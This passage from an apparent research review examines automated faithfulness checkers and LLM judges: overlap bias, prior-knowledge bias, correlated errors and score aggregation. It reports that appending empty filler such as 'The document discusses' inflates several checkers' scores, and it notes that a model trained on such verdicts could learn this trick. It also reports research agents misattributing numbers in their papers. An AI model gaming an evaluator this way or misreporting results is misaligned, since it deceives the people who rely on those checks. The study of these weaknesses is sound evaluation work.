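Chen and colleagues repeated the test on reference summaries, which people had written largely in their own words. FactCC accepted 41 percent of the originals and 37 percent of the altered versions. For the copied sentences, the figures were 73 and 65 percent. Its acceptance rate depended far more on whether the text was copied than on whether a word had been reversed. Reference summaries sometimes include facts that the article lacks, so some of the rejections were probably correct, but that doesn't explain why reversing a word made so little difference.

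Adding about 35,000 altered examples to a reduced version of FactCC's training data raised the share of altered copies it caught from 27 to 86 percent, with little change in how many true copies it accepted. But the new examples used the same kinds of alteration as the test, and BERT's results on HANS had already shown that such gains can be narrow.

### Real claims sorted by overlap

In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) looked for the same pattern in text that language models had produced in ordinary use. They ran three versions of MiniCheck, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo on the validation split of LLM-AggreFact, grouped the claims by task, and sorted each group into five bins by ROUGE-2 precision. For each bin, they measured the share of supported claims each checker accepted and the share of unsupported claims it rejected. If a checker's verdicts depended only on support, neither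 rate would change much from bin to bin.

Both rates changed with word overlap. In summaries and long-form answers, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims with high overlap. All five also accepted fewer supported claims when overlap was low, so they penalised answers that reworded the source. The overlap rule would make the same kinds of error on the Harwick example, but more severely, since it would miss nearly every altered copy.

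Word overlap is useful evidence because supported claims share more words with their sources than unsupported ones do. A reader with time only for a glance would be right to trust a near-copy more than a sentence full of new words. But a checker that accepted every near-copy would miss every near-copy with an altered fact, and a high average accuracy could hide this. Overlap also stops being useful once the reader has compared the facts, so someone who has seen "six" in the claim and "eight" in the notice learns nothing more from the six matching word pairs.

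The pattern also doesn't prove that the checkers use overlap. High-overlap errors tend to be small, such as a single wrong name, and are easy to miss in a long document. Supported claims with low overlap often combine or interpret several statements, which makes them harder to verify. A checker that ignored overlap but sometimes made mistakes on harder cases could therefore produce similar results. Some of the labels are also doubtful, as Seo and colleagues found in data from the same collection, and Godbole and Jia acknowledge that their analysis assumes accurate labels. Whatever the cause, the checkers' error rates vary with how closely an answer follows the wording of its source, so an average measured on one style of writing may not apply to another.

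### Easy and hard examples

ROUGE-2 is only one of the surface features that a checker could use. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024, published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025), Ramprasad and Wallace trained a small neural network to predict human labels from several such features, without giving it the texts themselves. The features were word-pair overlap, the share of names that also occur in the source, the similarity of sentence embeddings (numerical representations of meaning), the proportion of new words and sentences, and the length of the source relative to the summary.

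They then sorted new examples by how well this shallow classifier did on them. They called an example easy if the classifier got it right with high confidence, hard if the classifier was clearly wrong, and medium otherwise. They tested six checkers on each group: QuestEval, SummaC, AlignScore, MiniCheck, UniEval (a model that scores summaries by answering yes-or-no questions about them) and GPT-4o-mini as an LLM judge.

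All six checkers did best on the easy examples. QuestEval and SummaC lost much of their accuracy, measured by the area under the ROC curve, on the medium examples. The other four lost less on the medium examples but did poorly on the hard ones. UniEval, MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini were the most robust overall.

It is hard to tell how much of the fall comes from checkers relying on surface features. A checker that reproduced the shallow classifier would rank the easy examples perfectly and the hard ones exactly backwards, so any use of the same features lowers a checker's score on the hard group. But examples that mislead a shallow classifier may also be harder for people, and the study doesn't report how accurately people judged each group.

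Label errors would also contribute, because they are concentrated in the hard group. If 70 of 1,000 examples have wrong labels and the shallow classifier is right about the true relation 75 percent of the time, it will disagree with about 52 of the wrong labels and 233 of the correct ones. Wrong labels would make up 18 percent of the disagreements, compared with 7 percent of the whole set. By the formula for random mislabelling given earlier, a checker with a true J of 0.80 would appear to have a J of about 0.69 on the whole set and 0.51 on the disagreements, even though it judged support equally well on both.

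The test therefore shows more about what benchmarks measure than about how a checker works. Benchmarks contain many examples that can be decided from a few surface statistics, and every checker scores highest on those. The argument that checkers themselves respond to surface features depends on experiments that edit a text and leave everything else the same.

### Corrections and harmless edits

Ramprasad and Wallace took summaries that annotators had found inconsistent with their sources and compared each with a version in which a person had corrected the errors with as few changes as possible. A good checker should score the corrected version higher. They also had a GPT-4 model make edits that were not supposed to affect whether the source supported the summary, such as paraphrasing, simplifying sentences, substituting synonyms or reordering sentences. These edits should leave the score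 about the same.

GPT-4o-mini came closest to this ideal. QuestEval's scores barely rose after corrections, so its stability under some other edits isn't much of a strength. SummaC's scores didn't rise either, but they changed after harmless edits, as did those of UniEval and AlignScore. For some checkers, changing the style affected the score more than removing an error.

One edit added a source sentence that had little to do with the summary. The source supports the added sentence, but the summary's error remains. Every checker except QuestEval and GPT-4o-mini raised its score disproportionately, often by at least as much as for a real correction.

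A checker that averages over sentences should show some of this increase. If one of a summary's n sentences is unsupported and the checker scores every sentence correctly, the average is (n − 1)/n. Adding a supported sentence raises it by 1/(n(n + 1)), while correcting the error raises it by 1/n. So adding a sentence should raise the score at most half as much as the correction does, and only a quarter as much in a three-sentence summary. Averaging alone can't make the two gains equal, so the checkers must also have underrated the corrections, overrated the copied text, or both.

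A later study suggests that newer checkers differ a good deal in how they handle rewording. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, applied similar edits to summaries of legal judgments, science fiction stories and computer science papers. When GPT-4o paraphrased the legal summaries, the average score fell from 0.52 to 0.38 for AlignScore and from 0.33 to 0.21 for SummaC's second version. The average for the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck barely changed, from 0.84 to 0.85. An NLI model classified fewer than 1 percent of the paraphrased sentences as contradicting the originals, so the paraphrasing probably introduced few errors.

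Godbole and Jia found that checkers including MiniCheck 7B were less likely to accept supported claims with low overlap. The two results are compatible if low-overlap claims in ordinary answers are difficult mainly because they require inference, rather than because they use new words. A GPT-4o paraphrase may also keep many of the original word pairs, making the edit too mild to expose the problem. In either case, the evidence that rewording alone lowers scores is much stronger for AlignScore and SummaC than for MiniCheck 7B.

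### Sentences with no content

If surface features can raise a score, someone could add them on purpose. Ramprasad and Wallace searched the highest-scoring summaries for unusually common word pairs, which included "the document" and "document discusses". They combined these two into "The document discusses", a fragment that makes no claim. They also wrote a sentence for each checker asserting that the summary or claim agreed with the document, whether or not it did.

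SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck scored these phrases alone over 0.2 higher than real summaries. Adding one to the end of a summary raised its score by about 0.1 to 0.15, roughly as much as correcting a factual error. The gain was often larger than the difference in score between summaries from small models and those from much stronger ones such as GPT-4. The scores GPT-4o-mini gave changed very little.

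The researchers also printed a few examples, chosen because they were striking. The last column of this table, which is not in their paper, averages the scores of the claim and the filler:

| Checker | Claim alone | Filler alone | Claim with filler | Average of claim and filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
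| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

For UniEval and MiniCheck, the combined score is almost exactly the average of the filler's score and the claim's score. This suggests that the checker gives nearly full marks to filler that contains nothing about the subject, and the set-up then averages this with the low score for the real claim. Taking the lowest sentence score instead would remove the gain, and MiniCheck's score for the claim that water has a "structural memory" would stay at 0.005. SummaC's and AlignScore's combined scores were well above the average, so the filler apparently also changed how these models scored the rest of the text. With a threshold of 0.5, three of these four claims would go from rejected to accepted.

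Nobody trained these checkers on such odd input, so its effect may reveal little about how they score normal summaries. Ramprasad and Wallace reply that developers offer the checkers for any pair of source and summary, so it is unclear what would count as abnormal input. Their phrase also came from real high-scoring summaries, so it is less artificial than it looks. Still, a checker that can be fooled by filler may be accurate on honest text that contains none, so the filler result shouldn't lower anyone's estimate of that accuracy by much. The result matters most where a writer has a reason to seek a high score, as on a public leaderboard or when a model trains on the checker's verdicts and could learn to add filler or copy from the source.

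GPT-4o-mini resisted more of these manipulations than any other checker, but the same study found that it did worse when a source contradicted well-known facts.

### Negation and long documents

The evidence on negation is weaker than it first appears. Ramprasad and Wallace found that MiniCheck and UniEval often lowered their scores when a rewritten summary used negation to say the same thing. In one case, an author who "mistakenly believed" a test was on a certain day became one who "did not realize" that it was not on the day they thought. Mujahid and colleagues found much larger drops:

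| Summaries of | MiniCheck 7B, original | MiniCheck 7B, negated | UniEval, original | UniEval, negated | Negated sentences that an NLI model judged contradictory to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal judgments | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 56% |
| Science fiction stories | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 68% |
| Computer science papers | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 54% |

For the other six kinds of edit, the contradiction rate never exceeded about 5 percent. Mujahid and colleagues argue that a high rate is expected for negation, because a rewrite can preserve the meaning of a whole summary even if single sentences seem to conflict with it. But the example they print doesn't preserve the meaning. The original describes neural solvers that learn from observations of fluid dynamics, but the rewrite denies that they do and changes a problem that "remains unsolved" to one that "remains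 solved". A checker should lower its score for such a text. The NLI model may overestimate contradiction in negated text, so the share of rewrites that changed the meaning is unknown, and only human labels could settle how much of the drop in scores was a mistake.

*The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) avoids part of this difficulty by relabelling the negated statements. It reports that language models tend to classify a negated statement as a hallucination even when it has the same content as the affirmative form. This tendency is in the same direction as the results for MiniCheck and UniEval, and would lead checkers to reject supported claims such as "The library will not be open on 3 June".

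With long documents, the problem is often how the checker divides the source. The smaller versions of MiniCheck can process only a few hundred words at a time, so they score a claim against each part of the document and keep the highest score. To isolate the effect of dividing documents, Godbole and Jia ran MiniCheck 7B, which can process much longer texts, on both whole documents and parts of about 500 tokens. With divided documents, it labelled claims as supported 6 percent less often on average. It accepted fewer supported claims but rejected more unsupported ones.

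The researchers then looked at claims whose word pairs occurred in the document but not all in the same part. On 8 of 11 datasets, dividing the documents changed more than 10 percent of the verdicts on these claims from "supported" to "unsupported", while changes in the other direction always stayed below 5 percent. Overlap and acceptance fall together here, but not because shared words mislead the checker. As in the example of the Leeds roofing firm, the checker can judge each part correctly and still be wrong about the whole document.

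### Altered facts and newer language models

Language models from 2024 and 2025 did far better at detecting changed numbers than the checkers of 2021. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) took real claims from fact-checking sites, along with the evidence for them, and altered the numbers in the claims. When they replaced a number with a random one of the same length, the models rejected 79 to 97 percent of the false claims, with no worked examples in the prompt. The range fell to 56 to 86 percent for wrong numbers written out in words. GPT-4o caught 91 percent of the random replacements and 73 percent of the wrong numbers in words, while GPT-5 caught 89 and 86 percent.

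The difference may not be due to the wording alone, because the wrong numbers written in words may also have been closer to the right ones. True claims allow a cleaner comparison, because writing the correct number in words reduces its overlap with the evidence without changing the meaning. This made almost no difference to acceptance. GPT-4o accepted 80 percent of the true claims either way, and GPT-5 accepted 76 percent with digits and 77 percent with words. Replacing an exact figure with a range that contained it had a larger effect on some models, lowering GPT-4o's acceptance rate to 55 percent. People might also dispute some of those claims, since "between 20 and 30 percent" is a strange way to report 25 percent.

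The largest drops in *NumPert* came from claims that had number signs (#) in place of the figure. A claim with a missing number is neither clearly true nor clearly false, but the study counts "true" as the wrong answer, so these drops are poor evidence of a weakness.

A model that detects one changed fact may still be poor at judging how many facts have changed. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to add more and more errors to correct answers, producing five versions of each in a known order. A method that split the answers into claims and compared each by NLI matched this order better than LLM judges that scored the whole answer. The methods compared each version with a correct answer instead of a source document, so the result is only indirect evidence about faithfulness. Still, it suggests that LLM judges aren't the best choice for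 every kind of scoring, despite GPT-4o-mini's good results in the editing experiments.

Some developers now build tests of this sort into the checker. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that alters the evidence slightly and treats a match as unreliable if its score falls. One alteration removes the strongest passage, while the other three change only punctuation, capitals, spacing or symbols. The Harwick sentence with "six weeks" would match the notice just as well after those three changes. The detector would have to rely on a separate step that compares the numbers in the two texts to catch the error.

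The most recent judges still miss some single altered facts. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) changed one fact in a set of source passages and had language models answer questions from the altered passages. They then had GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash check the answers against the original passages. In one case, they changed the reported rise in attendance at women's basketball games from 48 to 35 percent, and the answer repeated the false figure in an otherwise accurate sentence. The judges reported an error in 84.6 percent of 1,212 verdicts on answers that adopted the false fact. They reported no error in any of the 42 verdicts on answers that gave the original fact despite the altered passages.

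When an answer contained both the true and the false version, the judges reported an error only two-thirds of the time. The correct statement may have made them more likely to miss the false one, though some of these answers may also have presented the two versions as a conflict. GPT-5.4 labelled which answers had adopted the false fact, so a few of the apparent misses could be labelling mistakes. The experiment didn't vary how closely the answers followed the wording of the passages. Testing whether overlap contributes to the remaining misses would require giving the same judges each false answer twice, once in the source's words and once thoroughly reworded.

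## Language models as checkers and their reliance on prior knowledge

General language models have advantages as checkers. Filler that raised other checkers' scores had little effect on GPT-4o-mini's, and larger models do better than small trained checkers on claims that take several steps to verify. But their extensive prior knowledge of the world can determine a verdict that should depend only on the source.

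### Accuracy compared with trained checkers

The strongest evidence for LLM judges comes from the benchmark whose labels Seo and colleagues corrected. They tested twelve language models and the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck. They ran the language models with instructions only and with nine worked examples added to the prompt. The examples helped all but one model. OpenAI's o1 came first with a macro-F1 of 88.7, up from 85.4 without examples, while MiniCheck scored 81.2. The comparison dates from 2025 and o1 from 2024, so current judges may well do better. The label correction may have favoured language models a little.

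Most of o1's lead over MiniCheck came from complex claims. It beat MiniCheck by 3.4 points on SciFact and the datasets from the MiniCheck researchers' collection, by 10.4 on HoVer, whose claims combine several facts, and by 15.8 on CoverBench, which includes financial tables and structured data. Training data explains part of the gap. Seo and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on ANLI, and it did about as well as MiniCheck. When they added 25,200 synthetic examples that take several steps to check, its score rose from 75.6 to 81.0 on HoVer and from 58.5 to 66.0 on CoverBench, closing about half of the gap to o1.

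Results from 2026 are less favourable to LLM judges. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, introduced TRIVIA+, a benchmark of answers that three language models wrote from supplied passages, some of them as long as 94,000 characters. Annotators labelled each sentence, with up to six people on disputed ones, and a single unsupported sentence made the whole answer unfaithful. The researchers compared a prompted judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a Mistral 7B model that they fine-tuned on labelled examples. These are the F1 scores for detecting unfaithful answers:

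| Benchmark | Prompted judge | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.825 | 0.996 |
| RAGTruth (question answering) | 0.617 | 0.671 |
| TRIVIA+ | 0.694 | 0.663 |

The fine-tuned model's near-perfect score on HaluEval deserves little weight, because a language model wrote those errors on request and they are easy to tell apart from ordinary text. Each method scored higher on one of the other two benchmarks. The published figures for TRIVIA+ imply that the judge accepted about 71 percent of faithful answers and 18 percent of unfaithful ones, which gives a Youden's J of 0.53. The fine-tuned model's J was about 0.47.

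The judge's advantage on TRIVIA+ came from long sources. The fine-tuned model scored slightly higher on sources under 1,000 characters (0.725 against 0.712), but the judge scored higher on sources over 5,000 characters (0.621 against 0.504). Giving the judge worked examples of three cases it had misclassified didn't help this time, and its score stayed at 0.692.

Both methods made many errors, but so did people. Single annotators were right only about 77 percent of the time during training, so the researchers combined several votes. They also chose difficult questions, ones on which a commercial model's answer shared few words with the reference answer. The error rates therefore describe a hard sample, and the judge was a 2024 model.

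### A newer judge and misattributed numbers

A much newer judge, Claude Opus 5.5, scored well on the usual measures but still accepted many unsupported claims. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied papers written by AI research agents, which run experiments and report the results. The source for each number is the set of result files the agent left behind. Annotators examined 256 numbers from 18 papers and set aside 45 that weren't results. Of the remaining 211, the files supported 158.

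The annotators found 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers in the agent's files, where they described something else. One paper gave a mean error of 0.045, which was a standard deviation from another experiment. Another reported an overhead of 1.57, which matched only the number of seconds a step had taken.

Searching the result files for the number is therefore almost useless as a check. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a rule-based checker that also compares the words around the number with the labels in the files. To guard against coincidental matches, it repeats the search with up to ten slightly different numbers and accepts the claim only if the real number matches best. They compared this checker with Opus, which received the annotators' written guide, the passage from the paper and the three best-matching entries from the files.

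| Method | Supported numbers accepted | Unsupported numbers accepted | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number appears anywhere in the files | 100% | 94% (50 of 53) | 0.06 |
| Rule-based checker | 49% | 13% (7 of 53) | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 36% (19 of 53) | 0.59 |

The sample contains more claims that the rule-based checker accepted than a random sample would, so its 49 percent is too generous. Opus has the highest J by a wide margin, but it also accepted almost three times as many unsupported numbers as the rules did. This is easy to miss from precision and recall alone. On the 129 claims not used for tuning, Opus had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.97, but accepting every claim would have given a precision of 0.73.

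All 19 of Opus's false acceptances were misattributed numbers. It accepted none of the six numbers that had no source in the files, although six is too few to show much. The pattern resembles the overlap problem, since the number appears in the source and only its connection to the claim is wrong.

### Judging truth instead of support

Opus could not have learned the results of these experiments in training, so its errors probably came from misreading the evidence. A different error is possible when training has already inclined a judge to accept or reject a claim. The judge may then assess whether the claim is true or likely instead of whether the source supports it. For example, a judge would make this mistake if it accepted the Harwick budget sentence because councils usually pay for library roofs.

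Ordinary benchmarks can hide a checker's reliance on prior knowledge because supported claims are usually true and unsupported ones are often false. Prior belief, like word overlap, is therefore a useful cue. Testers need claims that are true but unsupported, or supported but false, to detect this reliance.

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, called this reliance on prior knowledge "attestation bias". They first asked each model whether a hypothesis was true, false or unknown. They then paired the hypothesis with a premise that used the same names but a randomly chosen relation, such as "George Bush resided in Texas" for "George Bush is a politician from Texas". A model that relied on the premise would rarely report entailment, regardless of its first answer.

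When given random premises, three models of the time, LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B, were about twice as likely to wrongly report entailment if they had labeled the hypothesis true (1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times, respectively). A manual check found that about 10 percent of the random premises did entail their hypotheses, so some apparent errors were correct answers. Names seemed to trigger recall of memorized information, even though they don't affect the logic. For example, "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the same inference holds for any other country and food.

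*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) compares the effect to that of a hypothesis-only baseline, but attributes it to facts a model absorbs in pretraining rather than to dataset artifacts. Rebalancing a training set therefore won't remove this prior knowledge.

### Four combinations of source and claim

Ramprasad and Wallace tested for the same bias in a judge that scores summaries. They used ConflictBank, a dataset that takes facts from Wikipedia, changes them, and supplies a rewritten article to match each false version. Pairing both kinds of article with both kinds of claim gives four conditions:

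| Condition | Article | Claim | Does the article support the claim? | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Original | Original | Yes | Yes |
| b | Altered | Altered | Yes | No |
| c | Original | Altered | No | No |
| d | Altered | Original | No | Yes |

A judge that ignores the article and assesses only whether the claim is true can get everything right with the original articles, but it gets everything wrong with the altered ones. A judge that assesses only whether the article supports the claim should separate a from c exactly as well as b from d.

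A simple model shows what the comparison measures. Suppose the judge adds s points to a claim's score if the article supports it and t points if the judge believes it. The gaps between supported and unsupported claims are then

original articles: a − c = s + t

altered articles: b − d = s − t

If a judge does not rely on belief, t = 0 and the gaps are equal. As t increases, the second gap shrinks, and if t exceeds s, the judge scores the unsupported claim above the supported one.

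The gap between the scores that the judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave to supported and unsupported claims was significantly narrower with the altered articles, so prior knowledge apparently affected its scores. It ranked the unsupported claim above the supported one in 0.2 percent of cases with the original articles and in about 3 percent with the altered ones.

That is a fifteenfold rise, but from almost nothing, and the source still outweighed belief in 97 percent of cases. However, reversals count only cases in which belief outweighs the source, and a much smaller shift could move a claim across the threshold for acceptance. The rewritten articles may also have contained traces of the original facts, which would partly justify a narrower gap. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even when it came out in 2024.

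### Newer judges

In a larger test, *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found a much stronger effect in some judges and almost none in others. These judges mark an answer correct if it agrees with a reference answer. The researchers replaced the reference with a wrong one and wrote a candidate answer to match each version, which gives the same four combinations as ConflictBank. For a question about a goalkeeper, a plausible swap replaced Gianluigi Buffon with Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, and a random swap replaced him with Joyce John II, who was not a footballer.

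Thirteen judges graded answers from four question sets. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for five of them when the reference was swapped, from the least affected question set to the most affected:

| Judge | Random swaps | Plausible swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.5 to 59.8 | 0.2 to 13.2 |
| GPT-4o | 27.1 to 48.7 | 8.4 to 22.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 13.0 to 49.3 | 1.4 to 19.1 |
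| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 1.9 to 13.8 | 0 to 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 0.4 to 2.8 | 0 to 1.3 |

On the science questions, random swaps reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5 to 49.8 percent and its J from 0.97 to about zero. Half of the answers in each condition should pass, so this accuracy is no better than guessing. Llama 3.3 70B fell to 36.2 percent, so it followed its prior knowledge more often than the reference. Accuracy fell most when both the reference and the answer were swapped. In those cases, judges rejected answers for being false even though they matched the reference.

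Further tests support the view that the judges' prior knowledge causes the loss. When Lee and colleagues changed the reference to the wrong answer that the judge itself would have given, the loss nearly disappeared, so altering the reference was not enough to cause it. Losses were also larger for stable facts than for fast-changing ones, on which a model is likely to have less confidence. Larger models were also affected, and in some cases the larger model of a family lost more.

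Lee and colleagues describe the losses as substantial for all the judges, but that is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's figures. Random swaps are an extreme test, since a person told that the right answer to a football question is Joyce John II might reasonably suspect a misprint. Plausible swaps are closer to the conflicts that arise in faithfulness checking, such as an outdated fact or a disputed date, and GPT-5 lost at most 1.3 points on them. A reference answer of a few words is a weaker source than a document, which may explain why prior knowledge affected GPT-4o here so much more than it affected GPT-4o-mini with ConflictBank.

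Despite GPT-5's results, newer models can still use prior knowledge when explicitly told to ignore it. In *Task Matters* (2025), Sun, Bai and Dredze gave models a passage and told them to answer questions from it alone. Some passages contradicted the model's prior knowledge in a deliberately absurd way, such as by attributing the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with these passages than with ones that agreed with its prior knowledge, the largest drop of the six models tested. However, the paper tested how models answer questions, not how they judge answers, and few real sources are this implausible.

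In the same study, Sun and colleagues also tested GPT-4o as a judge on 50 examples. Its agreement with a human annotator, corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa), was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the human annotators. In one example, the passage recommended treating toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. The reference answer to whether home treatment was possible was "Yes". The model being judged gave the same answer but repeated the advice, and GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was harmful. A product that shows answers to patients should block this one, but a separate safety check could do that without mixing truth and safety into the faithfulness score. Sun and colleagues suspect that stronger models may be worse judges in this respect, but they didn't test GPT-5.2 as a judge.

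Language models that judge safety may have a related problem. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) cites work in which common safety judges missed many unsafe responses when the verdict depended on a description of the user. It also cites a finding that the best judges did better without instructions or scoring rules, which suggests they relied on their own idea of the task.

### When writer and judge share beliefs

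A judge that rejects false claims even when the source supports them is a nuisance to people who work with fiction, outdated records or disputed facts. For oversight, the greater danger is a judge that accepts plausible claims the source doesn't support. Language models tend to fill gaps in a source with details that are plausible given their training data. A judge trained on similar data is likely to accept the same details, so it will be most prone to miss the errors that the writing model makes most often.

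Such a judge could look much better in testing than in use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it accepts 40 percent of the unsupported claims it finds plausible and 5 percent of the others. If 30 percent of the errors in a test set are plausible to it, its false accept rate is

0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 5% = 15.5%.

If it then checks a writer that shares its beliefs, and 80 percent of that writer's errors are plausible to it, the rate is

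0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5% = 33%.

The same judge makes different errors in the two cases. Test sets made by altering facts are especially likely to underestimate how much checkers rely on prior knowledge, because the altered version is usually one that no model would have learned as true.

Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, two models that were both wrong agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

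Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even dissimilar models can agree on errors more often than random choice would predict. But models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often, so the questions can't explain all of the agreement. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy, and finds that question difficulty explains little of it. If the trend continues, a stronger judge will make fewer errors, but a larger share of them will be errors the writer also makes.

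Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading the other models. This judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

However, these models answered from memory, while a faithfulness checker is given the source. A shared false belief does no harm if the judge compares the claim with the source and detects the mismatch. The danger therefore depends on how much the judge's prior beliefs affect its verdict, and GPT-5's small losses are encouraging on that point.

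But the newer tests leave out the most relevant case, in which the source doesn't mention something the judge already believes. In ConflictBank and in the swapped references, the source contradicts the judge's belief. The Harwick notice doesn't mention the budget, so nothing in it would prompt the judge to doubt its belief. McKenna and colleagues came closest to testing this, with models that are now obsolete. Chauhan's audit is somewhat reassuring because the judge rejected many correct answers as unsupported, but without human labels we can't tell how many other unstated claims it accepted. To measure this directly, a tester could take claims that a judge believes, delete the supporting sentence from each source, and count how many claims the judge still accepts.

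Choosing a judge from another company may reduce the overlap in beliefs, but it can also change how strict the verdicts are. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Opus 5.5 re-grade 30 of the agents' papers for research integrity, using the same instructions and criteria as the benchmark's official judge, GPT-6 Astra. Opus passed 12 papers, GPT-6 Astra passed 6, and they disagreed on 8. Each judge was highly consistent when it graded the same paper again, so random variation explains little of the difference. Without human verdicts, the comparison can't show which judge was right, but it does show that a judge can be consistent and still be inaccurate.

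### Reasoning and visible evidence

Reasoning before the verdict seems to help most in models trained to do it. In tests by Lee and colleagues, Qwen3 30B lost 49.3 points on science questions with random swaps, while its reasoning version lost 13.8. The two versions also differ in their training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

Asking an ordinary model to reason had mixed results. Lee and colleagues tried several prompts with GPT-4o. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss from plausible swaps on all four question sets, in one case from 10.9 to 2.3 points. With random swaps, it increased the loss on three of the four, including from 48.7 to 66.2 points on science questions. Reasoning apparently made the model more likely to reject an implausible reference. A more direct instruction reduced the loss in every case, but the loss from random swaps on science questions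 was still 34.1 points.

Seo and colleagues trained their small checker to answer either directly or after writing out its reasoning, and the two modes scored about the same. They still considered the reasoning useful because it lets a person spot possible errors. That benefit depends on someone reading the reasoning critically.

Another option is to repeat the source in the prompt. Sun and colleagues found that models followed a passage more closely when it appeared several times, and that this worked about as well as, or better than, adding an explanation of why the passage differed from the model's belief. They tested this only on question answering. They also warn that a model that follows its context too readily is easier to manipulate through instructions hidden in a document, which is a concern for a judge that reads text from the web.

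Opus accepted the 19 misattributed numbers even though it was given the best-matching entries, so supplying the evidence isn't enough. Requiring a second check on that evidence worked better. On the 129 claims not used for tuning, Opus and the rule-based checker both accepted 52, of which 51 were supported. But those 51 were only 54 percent of the supported claims, so a reviewer who relied on the checkers' agreement would have to check the remaining claims by hand.

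## How errors on single claims add up across answers and systems

Readers usually want a verdict on a whole answer, and developers want a score for a whole system. Both combine verdicts on single claims, including their errors. A checker can therefore judge single claims well but sort answers poorly. A system's average score can still be usable even if the checker often errs on single claims.

### When every claim must pass

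Under the strict definition of faithfulness, a checker should pass an answer only if it accepts every claim. Suppose a checker has a true accept rate t of 0.95 and a false accept rate f of 0.3, and its errors on different claims are independent. An answer with n claims, k of them unsupported, then passes with probability

t^(n − k) × f^k.

Suppose a checker accepts 95 percent of supported claims and 30 percent of unsupported ones, its errors are independent, and an answer passes only if every claim is accepted. A fully supported answer with ten claims then passes 60 percent of the time (0.95^10). If one of the ten claims is unsupported, the answer passes 19 percent of the time (0.95^9 × 0.3). Youden's J, the true accept rate minus the false accept rate, falls from 0.65 for single claims to 0.41 for these answers. With 20 claims, a fully supported answer passes 36 percent of the time. To pass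 95 percent of fully supported ten-claim answers, the checker would have to accept 99.5 percent of supported claims.

The checker rejects the answer with one unsupported claim 81 percent of the time, but it flags the unsupported claim only 70 percent of the time. In the other 11 percent of cases, it flags only supported claims. A reader who looks those claims up will find nothing wrong and may then trust the rest of the answer, including the unsupported claim.

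Errors within an answer are unlikely to be independent, because the same writer produced all of its claims in much the same style. In the overlap experiment by Godbole and Jia, checkers accepted more claims of both kinds when the wording was close to the source. The table shows what this could do to ten-claim answers, with invented rates that average 0.95 and 0.30:

| Answers | True accept rate | False accept rate | Fully supported answer passes | Answer with one unsupported claim passes |
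|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alike | 0.95 | 0.30 | 60% | 19% |
| Close to the source's wording | 0.99 | 0.50 | 90% | 46% |
| Heavily reworded | 0.91 | 0.10 | 39% | 4% |
| Half close, half reworded | 0.95 | 0.30 | 65% | 25% |

Correlation makes both sound answers and answers with an error more likely to pass. It also makes the outcome depend on style, because an answer that contains an error but uses the source's wording passes more often than a sound answer in new words.

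Errors can also be correlated between checkers, which limits what a second opinion is worth. If two checkers each accept 30 percent of unsupported claims and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both accept an unsupported claim with probability

f² + ρ × f × (1 − f).

If two checkers each err on 30 percent of claims, both will be wrong on the same claim 9 percent of the time if their errors are independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which would raise the figure to 21 percent. Those judges were choosing the better of two responses, not checking claims against sources, so the correlation may be different for faithfulness. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, and their majority vote was right 93.3 percent of the time, so voting added very little.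 In a larger panel of ten judges (five small models with two prompts each), the average correlation was only 0.21, but the panel's average error rate was still about as noisy as that of 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar reduction in the effective number of judges, and its best single judge outperformed the whole panel.

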